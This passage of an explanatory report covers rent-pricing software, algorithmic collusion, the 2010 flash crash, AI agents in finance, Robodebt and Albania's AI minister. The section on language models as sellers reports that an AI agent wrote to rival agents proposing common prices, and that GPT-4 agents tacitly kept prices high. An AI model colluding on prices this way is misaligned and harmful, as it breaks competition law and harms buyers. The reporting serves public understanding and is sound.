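The settlement lasts seven years, although the department can end it after four, and includes no damages. Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, a group that campaigns against corporate concentration, called it a sham in a statement quoted by Common Dreams and argued that "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing". He has a point, because landlords advertise many of their rents online, and competing landlords can still get recommendations from one vendor's model that uses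 those advertised rents in the same way everywhere. Under the settlement, the recommendations draw on less information about rivals, and each landlord's settings are more individual. It is unclear whether rents will fall as a result.

In May 2026, a federal judge in North Carolina approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, according to Dixon (2026), *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. The settlement did not end the case for RealPage, because the same court later refused to dismiss the claims of the states that had sued alongside the department, as Perlman (2026) reported in *DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't End States' Antitrust Claims*.

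The department had also sued six large landlords, and it has been settling with them one by one. Courthouse News reports that Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 rental units, settled in August 2025 and that the judge has since approved the settlement. The US Department of Justice issued its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on Willow Bridge in July 2026 and its statement on Pinnacle in September.

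Renters brought their own class action in Tennessee against RealPage and about 50 owners and operators. The settlements create a $359,925,000 fund for people who rented in buildings licensed to use RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025, according to the official claims website (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). The court approved them in October 2026 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The fund is less than a tenth of what the Council of Economic Advisers estimated that renters lost in 2023 alone. Several state enforcers are appealing because the settlements could stop them from seeking damages, and 25 other states support the appeal (Perlman, 2026, *States Back AGs' 6th Circ. Bid To Keep RealPage Rent Claims*).

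The defendants in the renters' case deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right. After four years of litigation, there is still no verdict on whether landlords make an agreement by following the same program's advice.

### New York's and California's laws

Two large states have acted against rent-setting software. In October 2025 New York banned landlords from setting rents with an algorithm that performs a "coordinating function". The term covers software that collects prices, supply levels or lease dates from two or more owners, processes them and recommends rents, renewal terms or occupancy levels. The law makes no exception for public data, which brings it close to Hepner's position. RealPage sued the state a month later, arguing that its recommendations are speech protected by the constitution.

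California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to all industries. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to recommend or influence a price. The law prohibits using one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it prohibits coercing someone to adopt the price it recommends. The ban on coercion targets the kind of pressure that, according to the 2024 complaint, RealPage's pricing advisers put on managers who wanted to depart from a recommendation. The law also makes it easier for plaintiffs to get a case past its first stage.

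### High prices without an agreement

RealPage's customers shared a vendor, but even sellers who use unrelated pricing programs and exchange no private data may end up charging more than they would under competition.

Economists have long known how competing sellers can keep prices high without an agreement. Two petrol stations on the same road can each win customers by cutting prices, but only until the other responds. If each expects a cut to start a price war, both may prefer to keep prices high, even if they have never spoken. This is called tacit collusion. It is generally legal, because there is no agreement to prosecute, but people find it hard to sustain. The newer question is whether pricing programs can learn it through trial and error.

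Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this in a simulated market. Two sellers offered similar products, and a program chose each seller's price from 15 options in every round. The programs used Q-learning, a simple method in which software keeps a table of how profitable each action has turned out to be in each situation. Here the situation, *s*, was the pair of prices in the previous round. After charging a price *p* and earning a profit *π*, the program updated its table:

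new *Q*(*s*, *p*) = (1 − *w*)·*Q*(*s*, *p*) + *w*·[*π* + *δ*·max *Q*(*s′*, *p′*)].

The weight *w* determines how much the latest experience counts. The last term is the value of the best price *p′* available in the new situation *s′*, discounted by *δ*, which was 0.95 in the main experiment. The value of a price therefore depends on both the profit it brings now and the situation it leads to. With 225 possible pairs of past prices and 15 possible prices, the table has 3,375 entries. The program often picks prices at random at first, then gradually relies more on the table.

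Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could not communicate. Each unit cost 1 to make. Under ordinary competition, both sellers would have charged about 1.47, while a monopolist selling both products would have charged about 1.93. The authors measured the outcome by how much of the distance from competitive to monopoly profit the programs covered:

*Δ* = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

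*Δ* is 0 under full competition and 1 under monopoly. It was typically between 0.7 and 0.9, and about 0.85 in the main example. Adding sellers weakened the effect but did not remove it. *Δ* was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

High prices alone could mean that the programs had failed to learn how to compete. To check, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round after training had finished. The other program had learned to punish such cuts, and it lowered its own price in response. Both then gradually returned to their earlier prices over the next several rounds. In most cases, the initial price cut was unprofitable.

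The main weakness of the experiment is that the programs took so long to settle. In the main example, they needed an average of about 850,000 rounds, which would take more than 2,300 years at one price change a day. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but it would need a good model of its rivals. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, examined how this algorithm works and saw "no immediate reason for alarm".

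#### German petrol stations

Evidence from a real market came at about the same time. German petrol stations must report every price change to the authorities, and pricing software became widely available to them around 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) used these records to study how margins (retail price minus wholesale cost) changed.

The researchers had no list of the stations that had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent and smaller price changes and faster reactions to a nearby rival. They counted a station as an adopter if its behaviour changed in several of these ways at about the same time. Because stations might have adopted the software when their margins were about to change anyway, the researchers relied on decisions at brand headquarters, which affect whether a station adopts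 but shouldn't depend on that station's local conditions.

Adopting the software raised margins by about 9% on average, but not at stations with no local competitor. If the software had mainly helped stations to predict demand, it should have raised these local monopolists' margins too. In places with exactly two stations, margins didn't change when one adopted the software but rose by 28% when both did. The rise began only about a year after both had adopted it, roughly as one would expect if the programs needed time to learn.

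The study doesn't establish how the programs did it. Its data did not show whose software a station used, so two stations on the same road may have rented theirs from the same supplier. They would then resemble RealPage's landlords more than Calvano's independent learners.

#### Language models as sellers

Language models make the Q-learning result seem less remote because they are already trained and can set sensible prices almost at once. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices in a market much like Calvano's. In each round, the model received recent prices and profits and the notes it had written for itself, then chose a price. Its instructions were to seek long-run profit, and they did not mention collusion.

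Within 300 rounds, pairs of these agents were charging well above the competitive price, and their notes often mentioned wanting to avoid a price war. The wording of their instructions had a large effect. Agents charged less when the instructions reminded them that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, although they still charged more than the competitive price. A firm could therefore raise prices through an innocent-looking phrase in its instructions, and its managers might never find out that the phrase was the cause.

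Newer, more capable models than GPT-4 have gone beyond tacit collusion. In February 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run simulated shops, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had written to competing agents to propose common prices, and that those agents had raised theirs. Claude's instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise the shop's bank balance. This was an explicit agreement, of the kind that antitrust law has always covered when people make it. These are all experiments, and they don't show how often companies let language models set real prices without supervision.

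### Who gained control over prices

RealPage's case resembles the earlier example of the grocers who all rent one ordering program. Landlords wanted more revenue and chose software that promised it. RealPage set the price limits, and its advisers pressed managers to accept the recommended rents. The settlement requires landlords to choose their own auto-accept settings and price limits, which suggests that the department thought RealPage had too much say over both. Some authority over rents probably moved from local managers to RealPage, and some moved to the landlords' head offices, which could now see when a manager had refused a recommendation.

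Landlords can take back the authority to set rents. Greystar agreed to stop using RealPage's software to set them, and it still manages apartments. If the government's account is right, landlords as a group had gained power, because each could set rents with less fear of being undercut. Renters had never controlled rents, but on that account they lost out because they could no longer count on landlords competing for tenants.

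The petrol stations are a harder case. Their owners wanted the software to make a profit, but nobody at any of the companies may have chosen to do that by keeping margins high through tacit collusion. An owner can still switch the program off, but would probably earn less. Drivers pay for the higher margins and can't switch it off, and a competition authority can't easily act for them if the companies made no agreement. California's new law might not help either, because it covers an algorithm used by two or more people, and two stations with separately built programs may not be using a common one.

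## Finance: trading by machine, and who decides on credit and savings

In arguing that machines are taking over the economy, Tim O'Reilly said that programs make more than half of all stock market trades. But a trade results from at least four decisions, and a program can make one of them while people make the rest.

Suppose a pension fund's trustees are worried about a recession and adopt a strategy of holding fewer shares. The fund's managers choose which shares to sell. A program then splits the sale into thousands of small orders and times each one, because a single huge order would push the price down before the sale was complete. A person or another program must also be able to stop the trading program if it goes wrong.

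Programs have long handled the third of these tasks, which traders call execution. High-frequency trading firms buy and sell within fractions of a second and try to earn a little each time. No person could follow the market that fast, so at these firms programs also decide what to buy. People still design the strategy and limit how much the program may risk.

### What "traded by algorithm" counts

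The closest thing to an official source for figures like O'Reilly's is the *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote that estimates of high-frequency trading were typically 50% of share volume or higher. The SEC took these estimates from press articles and had not measured the volume itself.

In *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets*, the European Securities and Markets Authority (2014) measured such trading in a sample of 100 shares in May 2013. The result depended heavily on the definition. Firms whose main business was high-frequency trading accounted for 24% of the value traded. When the authority instead counted every firm that changed or cancelled many of its orders very quickly, the figure rose to 43%.

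Neither figure covers all algorithmic trading, which also includes slower programs like the pension fund's. Even a complete figure would be little help in judging who has control. If the pension fund makes a sale entirely through its program, the whole sale counts as algorithmic, even though the trustees and managers decided what to sell and how much.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known case of trading programs going wrong lasted less than an hour. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and the SEC, the US regulators for futures and for shares.

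At 2:32 p.m. New York time, on a day when prices were already volatile and buyers scarce, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The fund company was selling the contracts to insure shares it owned, because it would make money on the contracts if share prices fell.

It used a program set to sell 9% of the contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. If the market traded 20,000 contracts in one minute, the program's target for the next would be 1,800, and if trading jumped to 60,000, the target would rise to 5,400.

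That is reasonable as long as heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers, but on 6 May it didn't. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts, but they hold positions only briefly and soon tried to sell them. With few other buyers, they passed the same contracts back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster as the price fell.

Terrence Duffy, the head of the exchange operator CME, told the US Senate that in the last moments of the fall, the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, after several participants sold a total of 1,100 contracts (Duffy, 2010). The gap between the best offers to buy and to sell widened to 6.5 points, 26 times the smallest possible step. At 2:45:28 p.m. the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. The market reopened at 1,056.75 points and rose to 1,097 within three minutes.

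The pause ended the price fall but did not stop the mutual fund's program, which had helped to start the fall. According to the regulators, the program kept selling until about 2:51, while the price was rising.

The seller, Waddell & Reed, denied disrupting the market. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* quotes the company's statement that its 75,000 contracts were about 1% of the 5.7 million traded that day, and that it believed it was one of about 250 firms trading E-minis during the sell-off. The daily total is a poor comparison for a program that worked minute by minute and sold most heavily when buyers were hardest to find. But the company had a point about size. The regulators noted that it had made an equally large sale before, using several programs and some manual trading, over more than five hours, compared with about 20 minutes in 2010.

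Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that some traders were also unconvinced by the official explanation. The dispute is mainly about how much of the fall was due to this one sale and how much to the general shortage of buyers. On either view, people chose the strategy, the contract, the amount and a rule that ignored the price, and the program followed that rule exactly.

### What a circuit breaker can take back

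A circuit breaker halts trading after an extreme price move. During the five-second pause, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades (IFM, 2011). This gave buyers time to come forward and removed the advantage of reacting first.

The exchange took back authority from every trading program at once, without needing to know which of them was at fault. This is a strong form of revocability, and five seconds without trading is a very small disruption.

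Software, not a person at the exchange, triggered the pause that day, by applying a rule people had set in advance. The fall took half a second and would have been over before anyone noticed it. In markets this fast, people control when trading stops mostly by writing such rules beforehand.

People can also undo some trades afterwards. While the E-mini was recovering, many individual shares were still falling, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. The exchanges agreed that evening to cancel those trades, but not trades with smaller price changes, such as a sale at half the earlier price.

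An exchange can easily use a circuit breaker to stop all trading programs for five seconds or an afternoon. But if it stopped them permanently, its members would have to hire and train people to execute orders, and trading would presumably become slower and more expensive. Nobody has had to find out by how much, because exchanges have chosen to restart the programs.

### Trading programs that learn to hold back

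A circuit breaker reacts to sudden price moves, so it would miss trading programs that keep prices wrong without causing such moves. Suppose two funds know that a share trading at $10 is worth $12. Each would like to buy a lot, but heavy buying pushes the price towards $12 and reduces the profit for both. They would earn more in total if both bought slowly.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether programs could learn this restraint. They simulated a market in which a few well-informed programs traded alongside others who bought and sold for reasons unrelated to the asset's value. As in Calvano's pricing experiment, the programs learned by trial and error and could not communicate. The programs came to trade cautiously and earned more than they would have by competing with each other.

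The programs reached this outcome in two ways. When there was little random trading, a program could infer from the price that a rival had bought too heavily. It then traded aggressively for a while, which made the rival's move unprofitable. When there was a lot of random trading, the price was too noisy for this, and the programs became cautious because of a flaw in how they learned. If an aggressive trade happened to lose money, the program gave it a low value and stopped trying it, so it never learned that the loss was bad luck. Because all the programs had this flaw, they all traded cautiously and all profited.

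This kind of restraint is bad for everyone else because the share stays at the wrong price for longer. It is also hard to prosecute, especially when it comes from a learning flaw, because then there is no agreement or even a threat. But the simulated market had only a few informed traders, while real markets have many more, who use different methods. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relaying a Financial Times report, mentions a Wharton simulation of this kind in describing regulators' concerns, but gives no example of real trading programs behaving this way.

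### What financial firms let AI agents do

The program in the flash crash followed a fixed rule. Financial firms are now adopting AI agents, which take a series of actions towards a goal and could in principle choose a strategy as well as carry it out. The best recent evidence on how much firms delegate to these agents is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms behave.

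In Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 86% of the 196 firms that responded to the survey used AI. Among the 105 that completed it in full, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people then made and carried out. Only 2%, or about two firms, had given agents broad autonomy.

In the regulators' survey, firms were willing to use agents for coding, internal productivity and customer communication. But Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or start payments, even counting planned uses. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide on trades by itself, according to 凤凰网.

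People at these firms don't necessarily approve every order, because ordinary execution programs can send orders on their own. A survey about AI agents would probably not count most of these programs. The firms are withholding from AI agents the earlier decisions about which strategy to follow and what to buy.

The previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), reports that 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making. Of these, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning that the system made a range of decisions alone but needed human oversight for critical or ambiguous ones, as The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* explains. In 2024, 2% of uses were fully autonomous. Comparing this with the 2% in 2026 can't show whether autonomy has grown, because the 2026 figure is a share of firms, and a single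 firm can have hundreds of uses. The 2024 survey also covered a different group of 118 firms.

Other surveys give very different results. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That would be about 58% of all the firms surveyed, compared with the British regulators' 2%. Most of the gap probably comes from the word "autonomy", which can mean anything from choosing which document to open to moving a client's money. The British survey is more useful here because it covered tasks with easily understood consequences.

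It still relies on what firms report about themselves. As with the lender earlier, a bank's staff may officially make the decisions but accept almost all of the system's recommendations. The firms that took part also don't represent the whole sector. The ten largest users accounted for 62% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly important, so a policy change at a few big banks could matter far more than the percentages suggest.

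#### Dependence on a few suppliers

The survey's findings on suppliers give more reason than its findings on autonomy to worry about whether firms can take back control from AI systems. Outside companies supplied 39% of all the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of the highly important ones. Three companies accounted for 79% of the reported relationships with cloud and computing providers, and three developers accounted for 54% of the reported relationships for access to AI models.

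For highly important systems from outside vendors, 81% of firms relied on the vendor's assurances and contract terms. Only 24% said they understood these systems in depth, according to 凤凰网. Lewis Silkin notes that firms rated many of their cloud suppliers as critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving one. Here too, much of the authority that banks have given up has gone to other companies. A bank that has never practised working without its supplier can't be sure what it would take to get that authority back.

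#### Many agents reacting at once

Central banks worry less about one bad decision by an AI agent than about thousands of similar ones. If ten funds employ different analysts, a surprising headline will lead some to sell and others to buy. If all ten use agents built on the same model, they may all sell within seconds, which economists call herding. Each sale could be sensible on its own, but together they could cause a crash.

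In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said she expects the financial system to "evolve quickly" towards agents that devise and execute trading strategies. At the time, trading firms were mostly using autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. Breeden argued that it was "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a person to oversee every action an agent takes (CNA, *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*). If she is right, people will control trading less by approving individual trades and more by setting limits in advance, as they already do on exchanges.

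The Bank of England is considering circuit breakers or "kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a crash, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. It is also running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Members of parliament had earlier accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach. It denied this in a letter, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

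Since then, warnings have become more frequent. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators across countries, called for tighter safeguards in June, and in November the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined what might happen when AI agents at different institutions respond to similar information (Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026)). Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of that committee, warned the same month that trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and leave markets short of buyers and sellers (Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026)).

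Hall did not ask for new regulations, however. He described a "new age of delegation" but pointed out that people have always had to delegate to others whose aims differ from their own. The comparison is useful, but thousands of copies of an AI agent could make the same mistake at the same moment, which is rarely a risk with a rogue human trader. So far these are forecasts and simulations, and the regulators have not blamed an actual market crash on AI agents.

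### Who decides on a loan

In lending, credit scores have shifted authority more than AI agents have, though they are an older technology. A credit score estimates how likely someone is to repay, and lenders often buy it from a specialised agency. The agency can then argue that it makes no decisions because the bank approves or rejects the loan, while the bank can answer that it merely followed the score.

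In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on this arrangement in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. It held that producing the score is an automated decision under Article 22, the rule applied in the Uber case, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score to decide on the loan. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank had formal authority over the loan, but the court based its ruling on the agency's real authority. Companies can still use credit scores under the exceptions to Article 22.

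The ruling also makes it legally important how often a bank overrides the score. A bank that regularly lends to people with poor scores after looking at their circumstances can argue that the score is only one factor. If a bank rejects nearly everyone below a certain score, the agency that produced the score has in effect decided. In both cases a company decides, though it may be one the applicant has never dealt with.

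### What households ask chatbots to do with money

The evidence suggests that hardly any households had handed their savings to a chatbot by late 2025, even though nobody could stop them from doing so. Banks, by contrast, have compliance departments that can forbid an agent to make payments.

Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues (2026), in *From Information to Delegation*, analysed 1.53 million prompts that 6,304 people in the United States and India typed into ChatGPT and Google's Gemini between August and October 2025. They divided the chat histories into about 505,000 conversations, each on one topic, and trained a model to pick out those about money. About half of the American users and 44% of the Indian users had at least one conversation about financial services.

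The researchers then sorted these conversations by how much authority the user gave the chatbot:

- **Inform:** the user wants facts or an explanation, such as how compound interest works.
- **Shape:** the user wants analysis or advice that could influence a choice, such as whether to refinance a mortgage.
- **Act:** the user wants the chatbot to carry something out, such as a transfer or a regular investment.

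| Level | US conversations | Indian conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | 63.5% | 72.1% |
| Shape | 58.6% | 49.7% |
| Act | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because one conversation can involve several levels. A user might ask what interest a savings account pays and then whether to open one.

The percentages in the table are shares of the conversations about financial services, not of all prompts. Applied to the totals, the "act" share is roughly 45 conversations in the United States and 13 in India. Bilal and colleagues describe almost all of these as budgeting and tracking tasks in which the user gave exact instructions, but their breakdown links more of the American ones to payments than to budgeting. Requests that left the choice to the chatbot, such as finding the best savings account and moving the money there, rounded to 0.0% in both countries.

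Numbers this small depend on the accuracy of the model that sorted the conversations. It scored about 71% on a standard measure that combines how many cases a model misses with how many it labels wrongly. Real requests to act were so rare that the researchers had to invent most of the examples of such requests they used to train the model. Still, even if it missed two out of every three, the American share would be only about 0.9%.

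The sample is a bigger limitation. A data company paid volunteers for their chat histories, and people with complicated or embarrassing finances may well have declined. In the American group, 58% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 29% of the adult population, and lower-income households were overrepresented. In the Indian group, 89% were in that age range and more than three-quarters were men. Chatbot users are generally younger than the population, which explains part of the difference, but the results can't simply be applied to all households. Retired couples with large pension pots, for example, would have more to delegate but were much less likely to take part.

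The share may also have been low because few chatbots had access to a user's bank account in 2025, and people rarely ask for things they don't expect to get. It therefore doesn't prove that people were unwilling. The FCA noted in October 2026 that agents could already manage payments and investments (The Paypers, *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*, 2026), so a repeat of the study today might find more requests to act.

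But advice was already common in 2025, and it can shift real authority to a chatbot even when no money is transferred. Someone who knows little about funds and buys the one a chatbot recommends is in the same position as the shop manager who signs whatever order the program displays. Bilal and colleagues could see what people asked for but not whether they followed the advice, so the study can't show how often this happens.

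According to the FCA, 80% of people aged 18 to 40 with little investing experience have turned to AI for help with investing. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told members of parliament in October 2026 that its rules do not currently cover tools that give general information rather than personal recommendations. Only 40% of consumers realise that they have no recourse if they act on such a tool's advice and lose money.

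## Government: Australia's Robodebt scheme and Albania's AI minister

A government can give a very simple program a great deal of power over people. Those who live on state benefits have only one state to deal with, and it can demand money from them. Savers, by contrast, can ignore a chatbot's advice, and a borrower rejected by one bank can try another.

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a single arithmetic division to claim debts from hundreds of thousands of people. Albania gave an AI system the title of minister, but its Constitutional Court has since found that the system holds no public office.

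### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australia pays unemployment and similar benefits every two weeks. Earnings in a fortnight can reduce the benefit for that fortnight, so recipients had to report what they earned in each one. The tax office had income figures from employers, but these often covered a whole year. The scheme popularly known as Robodebt compared the two sets of figures. The government began a pilot in April 2015.

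The scheme divided the annual income by 26, the number of fortnights in a year, and treated the result as the person's earnings for each fortnight. If this average was higher than what they had reported, the difference looked like undeclared income.

Suppose a fruit picker earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights, or A$2,000 in each. She then has no work for the other 13 fortnights, claims benefits and correctly reports that she is earning nothing. Averaging shows A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$300, she appears to have received A$350 too much each time:

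13 × 0.5 × (A$26,000/26 − A$300) = 13 × A$350 = A$4,550.

In fact she owes nothing. Both sets of figures are correct, and the debt comes entirely from the assumption that she earned the same amount all year. Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage, but people who spend half the year on unemployment benefits rarely have one.

Averaging can also err in the other direction. Under the same rules, someone who is on benefits all year and earns A$600 in 13 of the 26 fortnights should lose A$150 in each of those 13, or A$1,950 in total. Her average income is only A$300 a fortnight, which wouldn't reduce her benefits. If the department had applied averaging consistently, it would have concluded that it owed her A$1,950.

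Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the Royal Commission into the scheme, a public inquiry that could compel witnesses to give evidence. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), she calls income averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology".

### Who had to prove the debt

Averaging could have been a harmless first step. A mismatch between two sets of figures is a good reason to investigate, and an official could have asked the fruit picker's employer for its payroll records before claiming that she owed money.

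Under Robodebt, the government instead told the recipient about the mismatch and asked her to explain it. If she didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips or bank statements for a job she might have left years earlier, the scheme could use the average to calculate a debt. This could happen without any official judging the case, which would make the decision fully automated.

This shifted the burden of proof. Normally a government that claims a debt has to show that the debt exists. Here the government presumed that it did and left the recipient to disprove it, although the government had far more power to get the records. The scheme treated the fruit picker's silence as an admission, even though she might have moved house and never seen the letter, or worked for a farm that has since closed.

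The shift also made the scheme cheap to run on a large scale. Collecting evidence is the slow part of investigating a debt, and recipients now had to do it themselves.

### What the scheme cost

The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023), or about A$2,000 each on average. InQld (2023) reports that the government expected the scheme to save A$4.7 billion, but it saved only A$406 million and cost A$971 million. On those figures, the government lost about A$565 million.

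In 2019 the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful. The Royal Commission later found that it had produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the Social Security Act's rules for calculating income, according to a summary by APRA (2024), Australia's banking and insurance regulator. Australia has no counterpart to Article 22, the European rule applied in the Uber case, but the recipients didn't need one, because the debts would have lacked a proper legal basis even if a clerk had calculated them.

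In June 2020 Scott Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised for the scheme. The government also decided to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

Later that year the government settled a class action for A$1.2 billion. Most of this consisted of refunds and of debts that it stopped pursuing, and only about A$112 million was compensation. Recipients sought more after the Royal Commission uncovered more evidence, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, subject to court approval.

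### Who chose averaging

The Royal Commission heard 115 witnesses and published its report in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Prime Minister Albanese quoted those words in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* on the day the report came out.

People made the important choices about Robodebt. The Cabinet adopted the scheme as a budget measure, and *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* examines how concerns about its legality "were put to one side". The inquiry also heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether it was lawful.

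Morrison was social services minister when Cabinet considered the proposal. The commission found that he "failed to meet his ministerial responsibility" to ensure that Cabinet was properly informed, according to the Department of Social Services' transcript, *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. In another passage that Shorten read out, the commission described a "constant misrepresentation" that the scheme did not change how the government assessed income or calculated debts. Morrison rejected the findings that criticised him.

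Ministers and senior officials therefore set the goal, and they could have withdrawn the method at any time. Technically, they needed only to stop treating an average as proof, which they did in November 2019, more than four and a half years after the pilot began. They were presumably reluctant because the savings were already in the budget and ending the scheme would have raised awkward questions about the debts the government had already collected.

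Robodebt is strong evidence that a government can use software to take money from people on a huge scale without establishing that they owe it. But the Australian government kept control throughout, so the scheme is weak evidence that governments are losing control to algorithms. Automation mattered mainly because it removed the official who might have opened the fruit picker's file and noticed that she had worked for only half the year.

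### A minister without legal powers

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a cabinet that included Diella, an AI system with the face and voice of an actress. Diella had started that January as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services.

Rama wanted Diella to oversee public procurement, in which the state chooses companies to supply goods and services. Corruption in procurement has long been a problem in Albania and is an obstacle to its plan to join the European Union. According to bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*, Rama said that procurement decisions would gradually pass to Diella and that this would eliminate opportunities for bribery. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault quotes his promise that procurement would be "100 percent free of corruption".

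The parliamentary debate on the government's programme lasted 25 minutes. Opposition members banged on their tables and boycotted the vote, but the programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament, Fortune (2025) reports. During the session, Rama had the system deliver a speech from the chamber's screens. The speech included the line "I may not be human, but I am constitutional", according to the German broadcaster DW.

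The question of whether that was true went to the Constitutional Court. The Albanian president's decrees appointing the government had made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". Thirty-nine members of the opposition Democratic Party argued that the president had exceeded his powers by creating a new kind of ministry. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later.

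The court found that nobody had appointed Diella to the Council of Ministers (the cabinet). According to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), the court described Diella as an AI platform without legal personality that cannot act independently, and as a tool for processing procurement data faster. The judges added that using such a tool cannot create a public power or transfer one from the body that holds it. That body remains responsible for anything it does with the help of AI.

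On this reasoning, Diella may have no legal power to decide anything in its own name. If a ministry awards a road contract to the bidder that Diella ranks first, the ministry has made the award and must answer for it in court. Rama answers for setting up and operating the system.

The ruling is a limited safeguard because the judges never examined the merits. They rejected the request largely because the decrees dealt with one named prime minister instead of laying down general rules, and because this group of members had no standing to bring a dispute over the president's powers. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the judges did say public bodies need a clear legal basis for using AI, human oversight, and a way to suspend a system if its data may have been manipulated. But they did not test whether Diella meets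 those conditions. One judge agreed with the outcome but thought the majority should have stopped after finding that the decrees contained no general rules.

Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They argued that a minister has to be a human who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. They said that presenting Diella as a minister conflicted with the laws on how the government is organised, and so was more than a matter of image.

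The majority of the court held that because Diella is not a person, the rules on who can be a minister and what other jobs a minister can hold do not apply to it. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes this part of the judgment. The rules help keep people with conflicting interests out of office. The people who build and run the software may have outside business interests, even though the software itself has none.

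### The agency that built Diella

AKSHI, the state agency responsible for Albania's digital services, developed Diella. The investigative journalism network OCCRP pointed out that the agency was itself under investigation for rigged tenders (24 Orë, *Diella”, ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim*, 2026).

On 16 December 2025, three months after Diella was added to the cabinet, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors took action against AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy. Both were placed under house arrest, according to JavaNews' *Mirlinda Karçanaj jep dorëheqjen nga posti i drejtoreshës së AKSHI-t*. The government later replaced Karçanaj with Igli Tafa, who had run the national cybersecurity authority.

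Prosecutors suspect the two officials of favouring certain companies by setting unlawful criteria for tenders. They also accuse two other men, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiri, of intimidating rival bidders into withdrawing their appeals, according to *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*. Newsit's *Σκάνδαλο στην Αλβανία* (2026) reports that the investigation covers 19 tenders with a combined budget of about €59 million. By September 2026, the investigation had led to the house arrest of the head of Albania's intelligence service. Agasi denies the accusations against him.

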